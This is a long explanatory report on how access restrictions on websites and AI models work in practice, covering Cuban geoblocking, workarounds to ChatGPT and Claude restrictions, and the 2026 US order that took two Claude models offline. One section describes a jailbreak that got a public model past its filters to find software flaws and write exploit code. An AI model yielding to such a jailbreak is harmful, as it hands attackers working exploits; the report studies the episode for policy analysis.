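Six years later, *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) looked at one country, Cuba, in more detail and compared the blocking there with what US rules allowed. The researchers chose Cuba partly because a study there would put local participants at less risk than in other sanctioned countries. They first asked ten Cuban internet users which sites refused them, then tested about 10,000 popular sites over twelve days in May 2023 from a home connection in Cuba.

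The Cuban government also blocks websites, so the researchers had to work out who was responsible for each failure. They traced how far each failed connection got. If it stopped at the exchange point that all of Cuba's traffic passes through, they attributed it to Cuban censorship. If it got most of the way to the website's own servers, they attributed it to the site. They found 14 censored sites and 546 that blocked Cuba themselves, or about one in twelve of the 6,396 sites that worked from both the United States and Britain. (This doesn't mean that blocking had grown eightfold since 2018, because the earlier study counted only explicit notices.)

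The US embargo on Cuba is very broad, but it has exceptions for the internet. Since 2010, a general licence, a standing permission that companies can use without applying, has covered online communication services. It normally excludes services to Cuban officials, but it lets companies offer them services that are free and widely available to the public. In 2021, a US government fact sheet listed other kinds of service that might qualify, such as cloud storage and some online courses.

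Many companies blocked Cuba anyway. Of the blocking sites in categories the government had promoted, such as technology, education and communication tools, 44 percent offered a free version. They all blocked their entire site, so Cubans lost the free services along with the paid ones. They included an Adobe site with free tools for editing PDF files and Databricks, which has a free edition of its data-analysis software. GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code, blocked Cuba and said publicly that it complied with the embargo.

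This is the best evidence of over-compliance in these studies, because it compares refusals with a permission that already existed. The companies also can't easily argue that they had no way to sort their users, since they know which of their products are free and would have had few Cubans left to screen out of those.

This evidence still does not prove that each site blocked more than sanctions require. Ablove and colleagues matched sites to broad categories and did not get a legal opinion on every product. Software with strong encryption, for example, could still need special permission. By their counts, only 167 of the 546 sites said they complied with US embargoes, and some of the others may have been protecting copyright or avoiding hackers. Reasons other than sanctions seem less likely for Cuba than for most countries, since it has no strict privacy law and no history of large attacks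 on websites. The tests also relied on a single connection, though the researchers repeated many of the failed tests more slowly to rule out a bad line.

The researchers found 58 blocking sites registered outside the United States. Six of these, including the Bank of Montreal, disclosed that they followed the US embargo or were unavailable in Cuba. These companies may be applying American law that doesn't bind them. But a foreign company with American offices may have to follow US rules in part of its business, so each case would need checking.

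Ablove and colleagues found no case in which the US authorities had punished a company for providing a free online service in Cuba. Companies still have a financial reason to block access. A Cuban who uses a free PDF editor and can't lawfully upgrade to the paid version brings the company almost nothing, so even a tiny risk or a few hours of a lawyer's time makes refusal cheaper. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) describes the restrictions as voluntary responses to the complexity of applying sanctions to digital services.

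Companies can react just as broadly when a rule is new. After the United States announced a new sanctions programme against Russia, Amazon's cloud arm and Slack, a workplace messaging service, immediately withdrew support there, according to Ablove and colleagues. OFAC faced a backlash and issued a clarification stressing the government's commitment to the flow of information. This suggests that the companies went further than the government wanted. Determining whether they also went further than the rule required at the time would take a customer-by-customer account of who lost service.

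### What the users saw

Of the 546 sites that blocked Cuba, 88 percent gave no useful explanation. Many showed only an error code, and others let the connection time out, which looks like a network problem. The dating site Match.com mentioned the embargo in its terms of service, which Cubans couldn't open. Users who don't know a company has blocked them can't ask it to reconsider.

Cubans also had trouble telling American sanctions from their own government's censorship. One of the ten people in the survey listed a news site as geoblocked, but the tests showed that Cuba was censoring it. Gabriel Guerra Bianchi, a Havana photographer, told TIME that "sometimes one doesn't even know where these [blocks] are coming from". He had lost access to OpenSea, a digital art marketplace, which cited the embargo.

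Nine of the ten people in the survey used tools such as virtual private networks to get around the blocks. The respondents were more technically skilled than most Cubans, so the share among all Cubans is probably much lower. One user said the tools slowed down the day and made the connection more expensive, and another feared getting caught, because using them is considered illegal in Cuba. In Iran, where sanctions also limit access to secure versions of these tools, the Internet Society reports that people turn to free, less secure ones.

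## Do access restrictions keep individuals from using AI?

Restrictions on chatbots have not kept out people who badly want to use them. Scientists in China used ChatGPT to help write their papers in 2023, although OpenAI did not offer it there, and Chinese engineers were still using Claude in 2026. People who need a chatbot less, or are less free to get around a block, seem to give up more easily. When ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023, financial analysts there used less AI and published fewer forecasts.

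### ChatGPT in papers from China

In early 2023, opening a ChatGPT account required an internet address and a phone number in a country that OpenAI supported, which excluded China, Russia and Iran. The Chinese government also had its own restrictions. If these barriers had worked, Chinese research should have shown few signs of ChatGPT use. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) looked for such signs in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review.

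Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts that scientists wrote before it existed. They trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals, then ran it on about 78,000 preprints posted after ChatGPT's release.

A program like this might mistake English written by non-native speakers for AI-generated text, which would exaggerate use in China. The researchers checked for this by running it on preprints from before the release, when any positive result was almost certainly an error. In biology and medicine, the program wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of preprints from countries without access and 2.0 percent from countries with it. In the sample from computing, physics and other fields, it made more errors on preprints from countries with access.

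By August 2023, the program was flagging about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent from countries where ChatGPT was available. Over the whole period after the release, it was 7.9 percentage points more likely to flag a biology or medicine preprint if none of the authors had legal access. In the other sample, the difference was 2.2 points. Chinese authors had few legal alternatives, because other American chatbots mostly had the same restrictions and China's Baidu didn't open its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public until the end of August 2023. Many of these authors had therefore probably bypassed a block, although some may have paid an English-editing service abroad that used ChatGPT.

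### What the block might still have prevented

The block may have reduced ChatGPT use in China despite the high rate there. Suppose researchers in China would have used ChatGPT for 40 percent of their preprints if it had been freely available, and they used it for 22 percent. The block would then have prevented almost half of the use, even though China's rate was still twice the rate elsewhere.

Chinese scientists had an unusually good reason to want ChatGPT because they often publish in English. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found more AI use in biology preprints from China and continental Europe than in those from North America and Britain. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that signs of AI writing were about four times as common in papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan as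 in papers from Britain or Australia. South Koreans could use ChatGPT legally, so language probably explains much of the difference between China and the English-speaking countries.

Bao and colleagues therefore also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Even among these, their program was 2.2 points more likely to flag preprints from countries without access. This is the best evidence that the block prevented little use of ChatGPT, although it depends on the assumption that Chinese scientists wanted ChatGPT about as much as South Korean ones did. There was no significant difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, but few scientists anywhere had started using it to write by then, so this result is weak evidence about whether the block worked.

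The study can't show how often anyone used ChatGPT. Polishing one abstract takes a few minutes, and a scientist could do it on a colleague's account. A block might fail to stop such occasional use but still prevent most daily use. Bao and colleagues also warn that scientists may be more skilled or more motivated than other workers at getting around restrictions.

The test no longer works with newer data. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that almost 90 percent of papers in PMC, a large archive of biomedical research, showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025. When nearly everyone uses AI, rates of use can't differ much between countries. Chinese scientists can also now legally use Chinese models, so AI writing in their papers no longer suggests that anyone got around a block.

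More recently, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resale services that claimed to provide models such as GPT-5 without regional limits, and found 187 academic papers that had used them. Some of the researchers may have used these services to avoid high prices rather than a regional block. The count leaves out anyone who used such a service without mentioning it in a paper.

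### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is a more direct test because the same people had ChatGPT, lost it and got it back. On 31 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide sales. OpenAI responded by blocking all Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data in training.

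Many Italians looked for ways to get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with other EU countries and found that Google searches about virtual private networks rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban. Searches fell back over the next three days. The number of Italian users of one type of connection to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9 percent that week.

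Kreitmeir and Raschky think searches fell because people had found what they needed, but searches would also have fallen if people had given up. Neither figure measures how many of Italy's ChatGPT users regained access.

If restrictions kept developers who relied on ChatGPT from using it, those developers should have produced less code. Three papers have tested this with public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and their results conflict.

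The 2023 paper followed about 8,000 developers. In the first two working days of the ban, those who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release a new version of their software, but their release rate then recovered. Developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change. But releases are rare, and the paper's broader measures of output did not fall significantly.

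Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of more than 36,000 developers. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output over the first four working days, although developers closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers became more productive for a few days. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, so it may have been slowing them down.

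Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. During the ban, Italian developers' output fell by 6.4 percent compared with the other two countries. Among the quarter who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2 percent, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. The two studies may disagree because Kreitmeir and Raschky's covers only four days of the four-week ban. They also define beginners differently, since Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group includes about half of the developers.

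Bonabi and colleagues found about the same loss in developers' output over the full four weeks of the ChatGPT ban as in the first week alone. Output should have recovered if most developers had soon regained access, so this suggests that many beginners stayed locked out. The researchers assume that few people had got round the block in the first week, so they instead take the similar results as a sign that workarounds hardly affected their estimates. That assumption is doubtful because searches for workarounds peaked on the first working day.

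The developers don't seem to have switched to a lawful substitute either. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, remained available in Italy, but the losses were no smaller in the programming languages it fully supported. Copilot's subscription fee may have put off volunteers, since ChatGPT was free.

These effects are now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2026 are far better at programming. Losing access to one would probably reduce a beginner's output by much more than 15 percent. It would also give the beginner a stronger reason to look for a way around the restrictions.

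### People on a company's network

A study of financial analysts provides the clearest evidence that a block can reduce use. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, detection software found less AI writing in the Italian analysts' work. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts, and the effects were stronger among those whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted.

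An analyst at a bank may have had fewer ways around the block than a programmer at home. In a 2023 working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu and colleagues point out that employees may not be allowed to use a virtual private network (VPN) at work, while many open-source programmers are self-employed or work for small firms with fewer restrictions. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many organisations forbid VPNs. An employer's security policy can help enforce an AI restriction even if the employer has never considered that restriction.

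This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies recorded whose network people were using. The analysts may also have had less reason to get around the block. ChatGPT was widely expected to return to Italy, so an analyst could wait, while a scientist in China had no reason to expect the block to end.

The 2023 working paper also reports that the shares of Italian companies whose work was most exposed to ChatGPT underperformed by about 9 percent during the ban, with smaller and newer companies affected most. This is poor evidence of how many people lost access, because four weeks without a chatbot could hardly reduce a company's value that much, and the shares did not rebound noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Investors may have been more worried about future regulation of AI in Italy.

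### Claude in China in 2026

AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, became popular among programmers in China despite the company's restrictions on Chinese users and firms. Reselling access has become a business there. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

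Some employers paid for their staff's access to Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises a July 2026 *Financial Times* investigation, which found that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions. Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, reportedly gave staff corporate accounts linked to its Singapore business. These practices broke Anthropic's terms of service but reportedly not American or Chinese law. According to now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026), five ByteDance employees said that the company did not itself help them get Claude and had started the reimbursements that year.

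The reports don't give the number of people who were using Claude this way, but they show why leakage among individuals is hard to compare with leakage among companies. A ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription looks like an individual to Anthropic, but ByteDance pays the bill and benefits from the work. If Anthropic closes the account, ByteDance can reimburse the engineer for a new one.

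Anthropic was already trying to detect such users. At the end of June 2026, developers discovered that Claude Code had been checking for signs that a user was connected to China. An Anthropic employee described this as an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was stepping up its efforts to find and close accounts, including those of services that passed on requests from China. Anthropic said its detection was continuous and evolving. It has not published figures showing whether Chinese use fell.

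The detection code had at least one large effect, which Anthropic may not have intended. Days after developers found it, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work and told them to use its own product, Qoder, a person familiar with the order told Reuters. Alibaba may have feared for its data or welcomed a reason to promote Qoder. Anthropic had also accused it in June of extracting Claude's capabilities on a huge scale. Alibaba's order covered its whole workforce, while Anthropic had to find its unauthorised users account by account.

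### Use that employers don't approve

Employees also get round their own employers' rules. Salesforce headlined the results of a 2023 survey "More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work". That figure covers only people who already used AI, so the share of all employees was smaller. If a fifth of a company's staff used AI at the time, a little over a tenth would have been using unapproved tools. An unapproved tool may also be one the employer has never considered, rather than one it has banned. Salesforce also has an interest in making the problem look large, because it sells approved AI tools to businesses.

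Surveys may still miss some of this use, because people don't like to admit to breaking rules. Even scientists, who had less to fear, rarely disclosed using AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* describes a check of 200 computer science papers from February 2024, of which only two disclosed AI use. Six months earlier, Bao and colleagues had found signs of ChatGPT in about one preprint in eight. Some authors who didn't disclose their use may not have known they were supposed to, so this shows that people under-report using AI, but not that they were deliberately breaking rules.

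### What puts people off

Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy suggesting that bans rarely eliminate a forbidden activity but can make it inconvenient enough to discourage casual users. The same is probably true of AI. An engineer who uses Claude all day may put up with a slow connection, a reseller's prices and the occasional closed account, but someone who wants help with two emails a month probably won't.

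*Real Money, Fake Models* closely audited three of the services that resell unofficial access and found evidence that some of what they sold was not the model they advertised. A customer who pays for GPT-5 may get a cheaper model and never find out, so counting a reseller's customers would overstate how many people had got past a restriction.

Identity checks are a stronger barrier, but providers differ in whom they check. Anthropic reportedly asks for identification, including government-issued documents, when it considers an account suspicious, while OpenAI's programme for security professionals checks every individual applicant. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most lawful customers the trouble but misses forbidden users who don't look suspicious. Checking everyone catches more of them but turns away lawful users who have no suitable document or don't want to share it. An ID check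 also identifies only the person who opened the account, and someone else may be using it.

The surest way to keep individuals from using a closed model is to turn it off, because every unofficial route to it depends on someone having a working account. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 left no working accounts to share or resell, but only because it also cut off lawful users.

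### Models that need no account

Nobody can turn off an open-weight model in this way, because the developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its models under a licence that lets anyone use, copy and modify them. Running a large model requires expensive hardware, so most people use one that somebody else hosts. A host can refuse them, but they can look for another, perhaps in a different country.

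DeepSeek also offers a free chatbot. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89 percent of the AI market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia (Euronews, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026), the free chatbot and the open licence removed financial and technical barriers. American companies restrict their services in several of these countries, which probably helped DeepSeek too. But DeepSeek is the default chatbot on many phones made by Chinese companies such as Huawei, so its market share doesn't measure how many people turned to it because an American company had refused them.

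A large share of a small market may also amount to very few people. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that Belarus and Cuba had low overall AI use. The restrictions may have discouraged some people there from using AI at all, although low incomes and poor internet connections would have the same effect.

AI use is growing quickly in some restricted countries. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the share of people using AI rose by 31 percent in Iran, 28 percent in Belarus and 25 percent in Russia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. These figures combine all models, so people in those countries could be using AI more even if American companies are keeping most of them from using American models.

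Whether open-weight models defeat an access restriction depends on its purpose. If the restriction is meant to deny people the best available model, an open-weight model undermines it only to the extent that it is nearly as good. A restriction meant to keep individuals from having a particular dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, fails as soon as someone releases an open-weight model with that ability.

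Australia, Germany and the United States have also sought to restrict the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, and Microsoft banned its employees from using it in 2025. An employer can enforce such a ban on its own computers, but it can do very little to stop an employee from running the model at home.

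## What happened when the United States barred foreigners from two Claude models?

Less than five hours after the order arrived in June 2026, Anthropic had turned off both models for everyone, including Americans the order didn't cover. On the first night, this over-inclusion was almost certainly forced, because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. But the restrictions lasted 18 days, and that reason explains less of the shutdown as time went on.

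### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters blocked most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

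Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday and then told the Treasury Secretary.

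Accounts of the next few hours differ. Digital Today cites a Politico report that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the models itself within 24 hours, and that Anthropic refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official similarly said that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

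The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic needed a licence even for its own foreign employees. Amazon's cloud arm then cut off its customers' access too.

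Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the requirement for Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls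 but set no criteria for doing so.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department sends is-informed letters fairly regularly. They usually tell a seller of chips or chip-making equipment that it needs a licence to supply particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said that using such a letter was not new, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

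Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A department regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing that risk. But the firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country.

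To apply these provisions to Claude, the department had to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The Biden administration's framework had covered only a model's trained parameters, which a thief or a customer could copy and run elsewhere. Claude's users receive its answers but not its parameters.

The department also had to treat that person's access as an export, although it had taken the opposite view for years. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website at the end of June. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department didn't already have it. (The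 chip-rental rule of November 2026 doesn't depend on this argument, because it requires a licence for the chips themselves.)

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He doubted that the department's powers covered publicly available AI services. He also thought the order might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since courts have treated published computer code as speech.

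The procedure was also disputed. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters don't require one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the decision was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself. Kessler's answer concerned is-informed letters in general, so it doesn't settle whether the Act required more for an emerging technology.

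On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American startup that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington over the order. Legion had employees in Canada and said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its product. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and two other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. No court ruled on whether the order was legal.

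Without a ruling, the shutdown is harder to classify. If the old advisory opinions were right, the law let Anthropic keep answering foreigners' questions, and the letter could validly forbid little beyond sending copies of the model abroad or showing foreign staff how it was built. The entire shutdown would then have been over-compliance.

That is too harsh on Anthropic. A US official confirmed to Reuters that the order was meant to suspend all access by foreign nationals (*Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, The Express Tribune, 2026), so Anthropic knew what the government wanted. It was unclear whether the government had the power to demand this, but Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties if it had tested that power by continuing to serve foreigners. Obeying a clear order that may be unlawful is quite different from guessing at a vague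 rule and leaving a wide margin. The rest of this section interprets the order as the government meant it.

### Could Anthropic have kept its American users?

On 30 June, Anthropic explained the shutdown in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The timing supports this explanation, although companies have an obvious reason to blame the government for a shutdown. Anthropic had no more than a Friday evening to sort what it described as hundreds of millions of users. The earlier demands gave it no head start, because officials had asked it to withdraw the models, not to separate foreigners from Americans.

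Anthropic could have blocked every foreign internet address within hours, but that would have missed a French student in Boston, who has an American internet address and probably an American payment card. Even a French passport wouldn't show whether the student was barred, because US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. If Anthropic had kept serving a million users who appeared to be in the United States, and 5 percent of them were barred foreigners, it could have made 50,000 unlicensed exports by the next morning.

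Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties. The department can penalise a company for exports it didn't know it was making, as FedEx discovered, so an honest effort to sort users might not have protected Anthropic. The shutdown also cost little compared with those penalties, at least for one night, because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than a week and customers could still pay to use the older models.

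Fear of penalties alone does not explain Anthropic's behaviour that day well. A company acting mainly out of fear would probably have given in to the first call from the White House. Anthropic instead argued that the jailbreak was minor and took the models down only after receiving a formal order. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the problem. That may be true, but a voluntary pause would also have cut off American users.

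Anthropic's conduct in the following weeks is harder to explain. OpenAI was already checking identity documents for its cybersecurity programme. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted on the night of the shutdown that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Anthropic had 18 days and could probably have reopened Fable 5 to at least some Americans who were willing to prove their citizenship, but it never announced a plan to do so.

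Anthropic may have expected the order to end before a citizenship check was ready. On 18 June, one of its executives told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would be back within days. The company may also have wanted to avoid showing foreign customers that its best models were now for Americans only. If these were the reasons, the later part of the shutdown was partly a business decision to wait until access could be restored for everyone. But this is a guess, because nobody outside the company knows how hard it tried to find a way to sort users by citizenship.

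Mythos 5 should have been easier to keep running. Its users were a few organisations that Anthropic had vetted, and Anthropic could have asked each one to certify that only Americans would use the model. This might have taken several days, because American banks and software companies also employ foreigners and would have had to check their staff. The exemption of 26 June removed the need for this by covering the approved organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to check whether a customer was on the list, which any company can do.

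Anthropic could also have applied for licences, since the letter required them rather than banning access outright. But the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review such applications, and on 18 June the four House members were still asking what criteria Commerce would use and how long a decision would take. Applying would also have made little sense as a way to help Americans, who didn't need licences. Anthropic didn't mention an application in either of its statements about the shutdown.

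Anthropic's conduct after 30 June looks more like caution. The licence requirement for Mythos 5 had ended, but the company was restoring access only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones. No published rule kept them out, so the most likely obstacles were Anthropic's promises and Lutnick's right to reimpose the controls.

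Even this is not a clear case of over-compliance. Anthropic had been consulting officials about its choice of Mythos partners since the spring, when they approved its list of 111 organisations. It then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged the government's trust in Anthropic. The company therefore had good reason not to surprise officials again, regardless of what the law allowed.

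### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI restricted a model during the same weeks without an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

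OpenAI agreed. The next day it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. The Commerce Department's testing centre then examined the model, and the government lifted the limits in time for a general release planned for 9 July.

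No rule required any of this. An executive order of 2 June had asked agencies to set up a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government before release, and it expressly said that it did not create mandatory licensing. So for about two weeks, OpenAI turned away customers it could lawfully have served. It did this because the government had asked for a short list of approved partners, and OpenAI provided one. If the restriction was excessive, that was because of what the government requested, so it would be misleading to call it over-compliance by OpenAI.

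The letter to Anthropic may have frightened OpenAI into agreeing. Anthropic had refused an informal request on 12 June, and OpenAI accepted one two weeks later, after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Kessler encouraged this reading in July when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary system. Someone familiar with the Anthropic case had already told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime in practice.

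But OpenAI had to delay a model that nobody was using yet, while Anthropic had to withdraw one from paying customers. OpenAI had also been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so the talks began before the letter to Anthropic. It might have accepted a short delay anyway to stay on good terms with the White House. Two cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What one company can enforce

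The government made a product unavailable worldwide in one evening by writing to one company, Anthropic. It didn't have to write to AWS, the businesses that had built products on Fable 5, or their customers, because they all needed Anthropic's permission to use the model.

This method restricts only the company that receives the letter. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several could identify them too, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also write the code that exploited one of the flaws. If those results are right, anyone who wanted this help could have got it elsewhere throughout the shutdown. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

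The government's concern may still have been justified. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A jailbreak that reveals only minor flaws could be a sign that a more powerful one is possible. Nobody can know how much protection the shutdown gave, because that depends on whether someone would have found the more powerful jailbreak in those 18 days.

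The episode is also a poor guide to how most companies behave. Anthropic received a letter that named its products, and it could call the White House to argue. Most gatekeepers have to interpret a general rule on their own and decide whether a $20,000 client is worth the risk, so they have far more room for unnecessary caution than Anthropic did.

When the government writes to only one company, outsiders also can't easily tell why it chose that company. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. A published rule with technical thresholds would have let other developers check whether it covered their models, and would have made favouritism easier to detect.

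A future order might cut off fewer Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with reliable nationality checks could have obeyed the June order by excluding only the people it covered. Americans would have kept their access, but they would have had less reason to press the government to restore everyone else's.

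## How do corporate customers respond to limits on AI models and suppliers?

Three companies cut off their Hong Kong staff's access to Claude in 2026. Anthropic's terms probably did forbid the use, so the companies were most likely correcting a breach rather than showing the kind of caution that led banks to stop serving whole countries. Limits on suppliers leave more room for unnecessary caution, because a company that wants to please the government may drop a supplier it can still lawfully use. Even so, two large American banks kept using Claude outside Hong Kong after the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk.

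### Who may use Claude, and where

Anthropic lists the countries where people may use Claude, so it can exclude a place by leaving it off the list, without announcing anything. An early version of the list had 95 countries, including Singapore and Taiwan, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*.

Anthropic restricted access by location before it added an ownership test in September 2025. Anthropic (2024) told customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud that they and their users could use it only in supported countries. Its current standard terms for businesses make the same policy part of the contract.

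According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the resulting rules exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered in one, and companies controlled by owners from such regions. A company registered in an unsupported region also can't give Claude to its employees abroad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) adds that any company headquartered in an unsupported region is excluded.

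Here is how these rules would apply to some imaginary users, given that Anthropic doesn't support Hong Kong, mainland China or Russia:

| User | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A New York bank's employee, working in Hong Kong | No | The employee is in an unsupported region |
| The same employee, on a trip to Singapore | Yes | Both the employee and the employer qualify |
| A London employee of a company registered in Hong Kong | No | The employer is in an unsupported region |
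| A Singapore company, 60 percent owned from Beijing | No | Its majority owner is in an unsupported region |
| A Singapore company with one Chinese shareholder, who owns 20 percent and has no control | Yes | The Chinese stake is too small |
| A Russian citizen living in London and working for a British firm | Yes | The rules don't mention citizenship |

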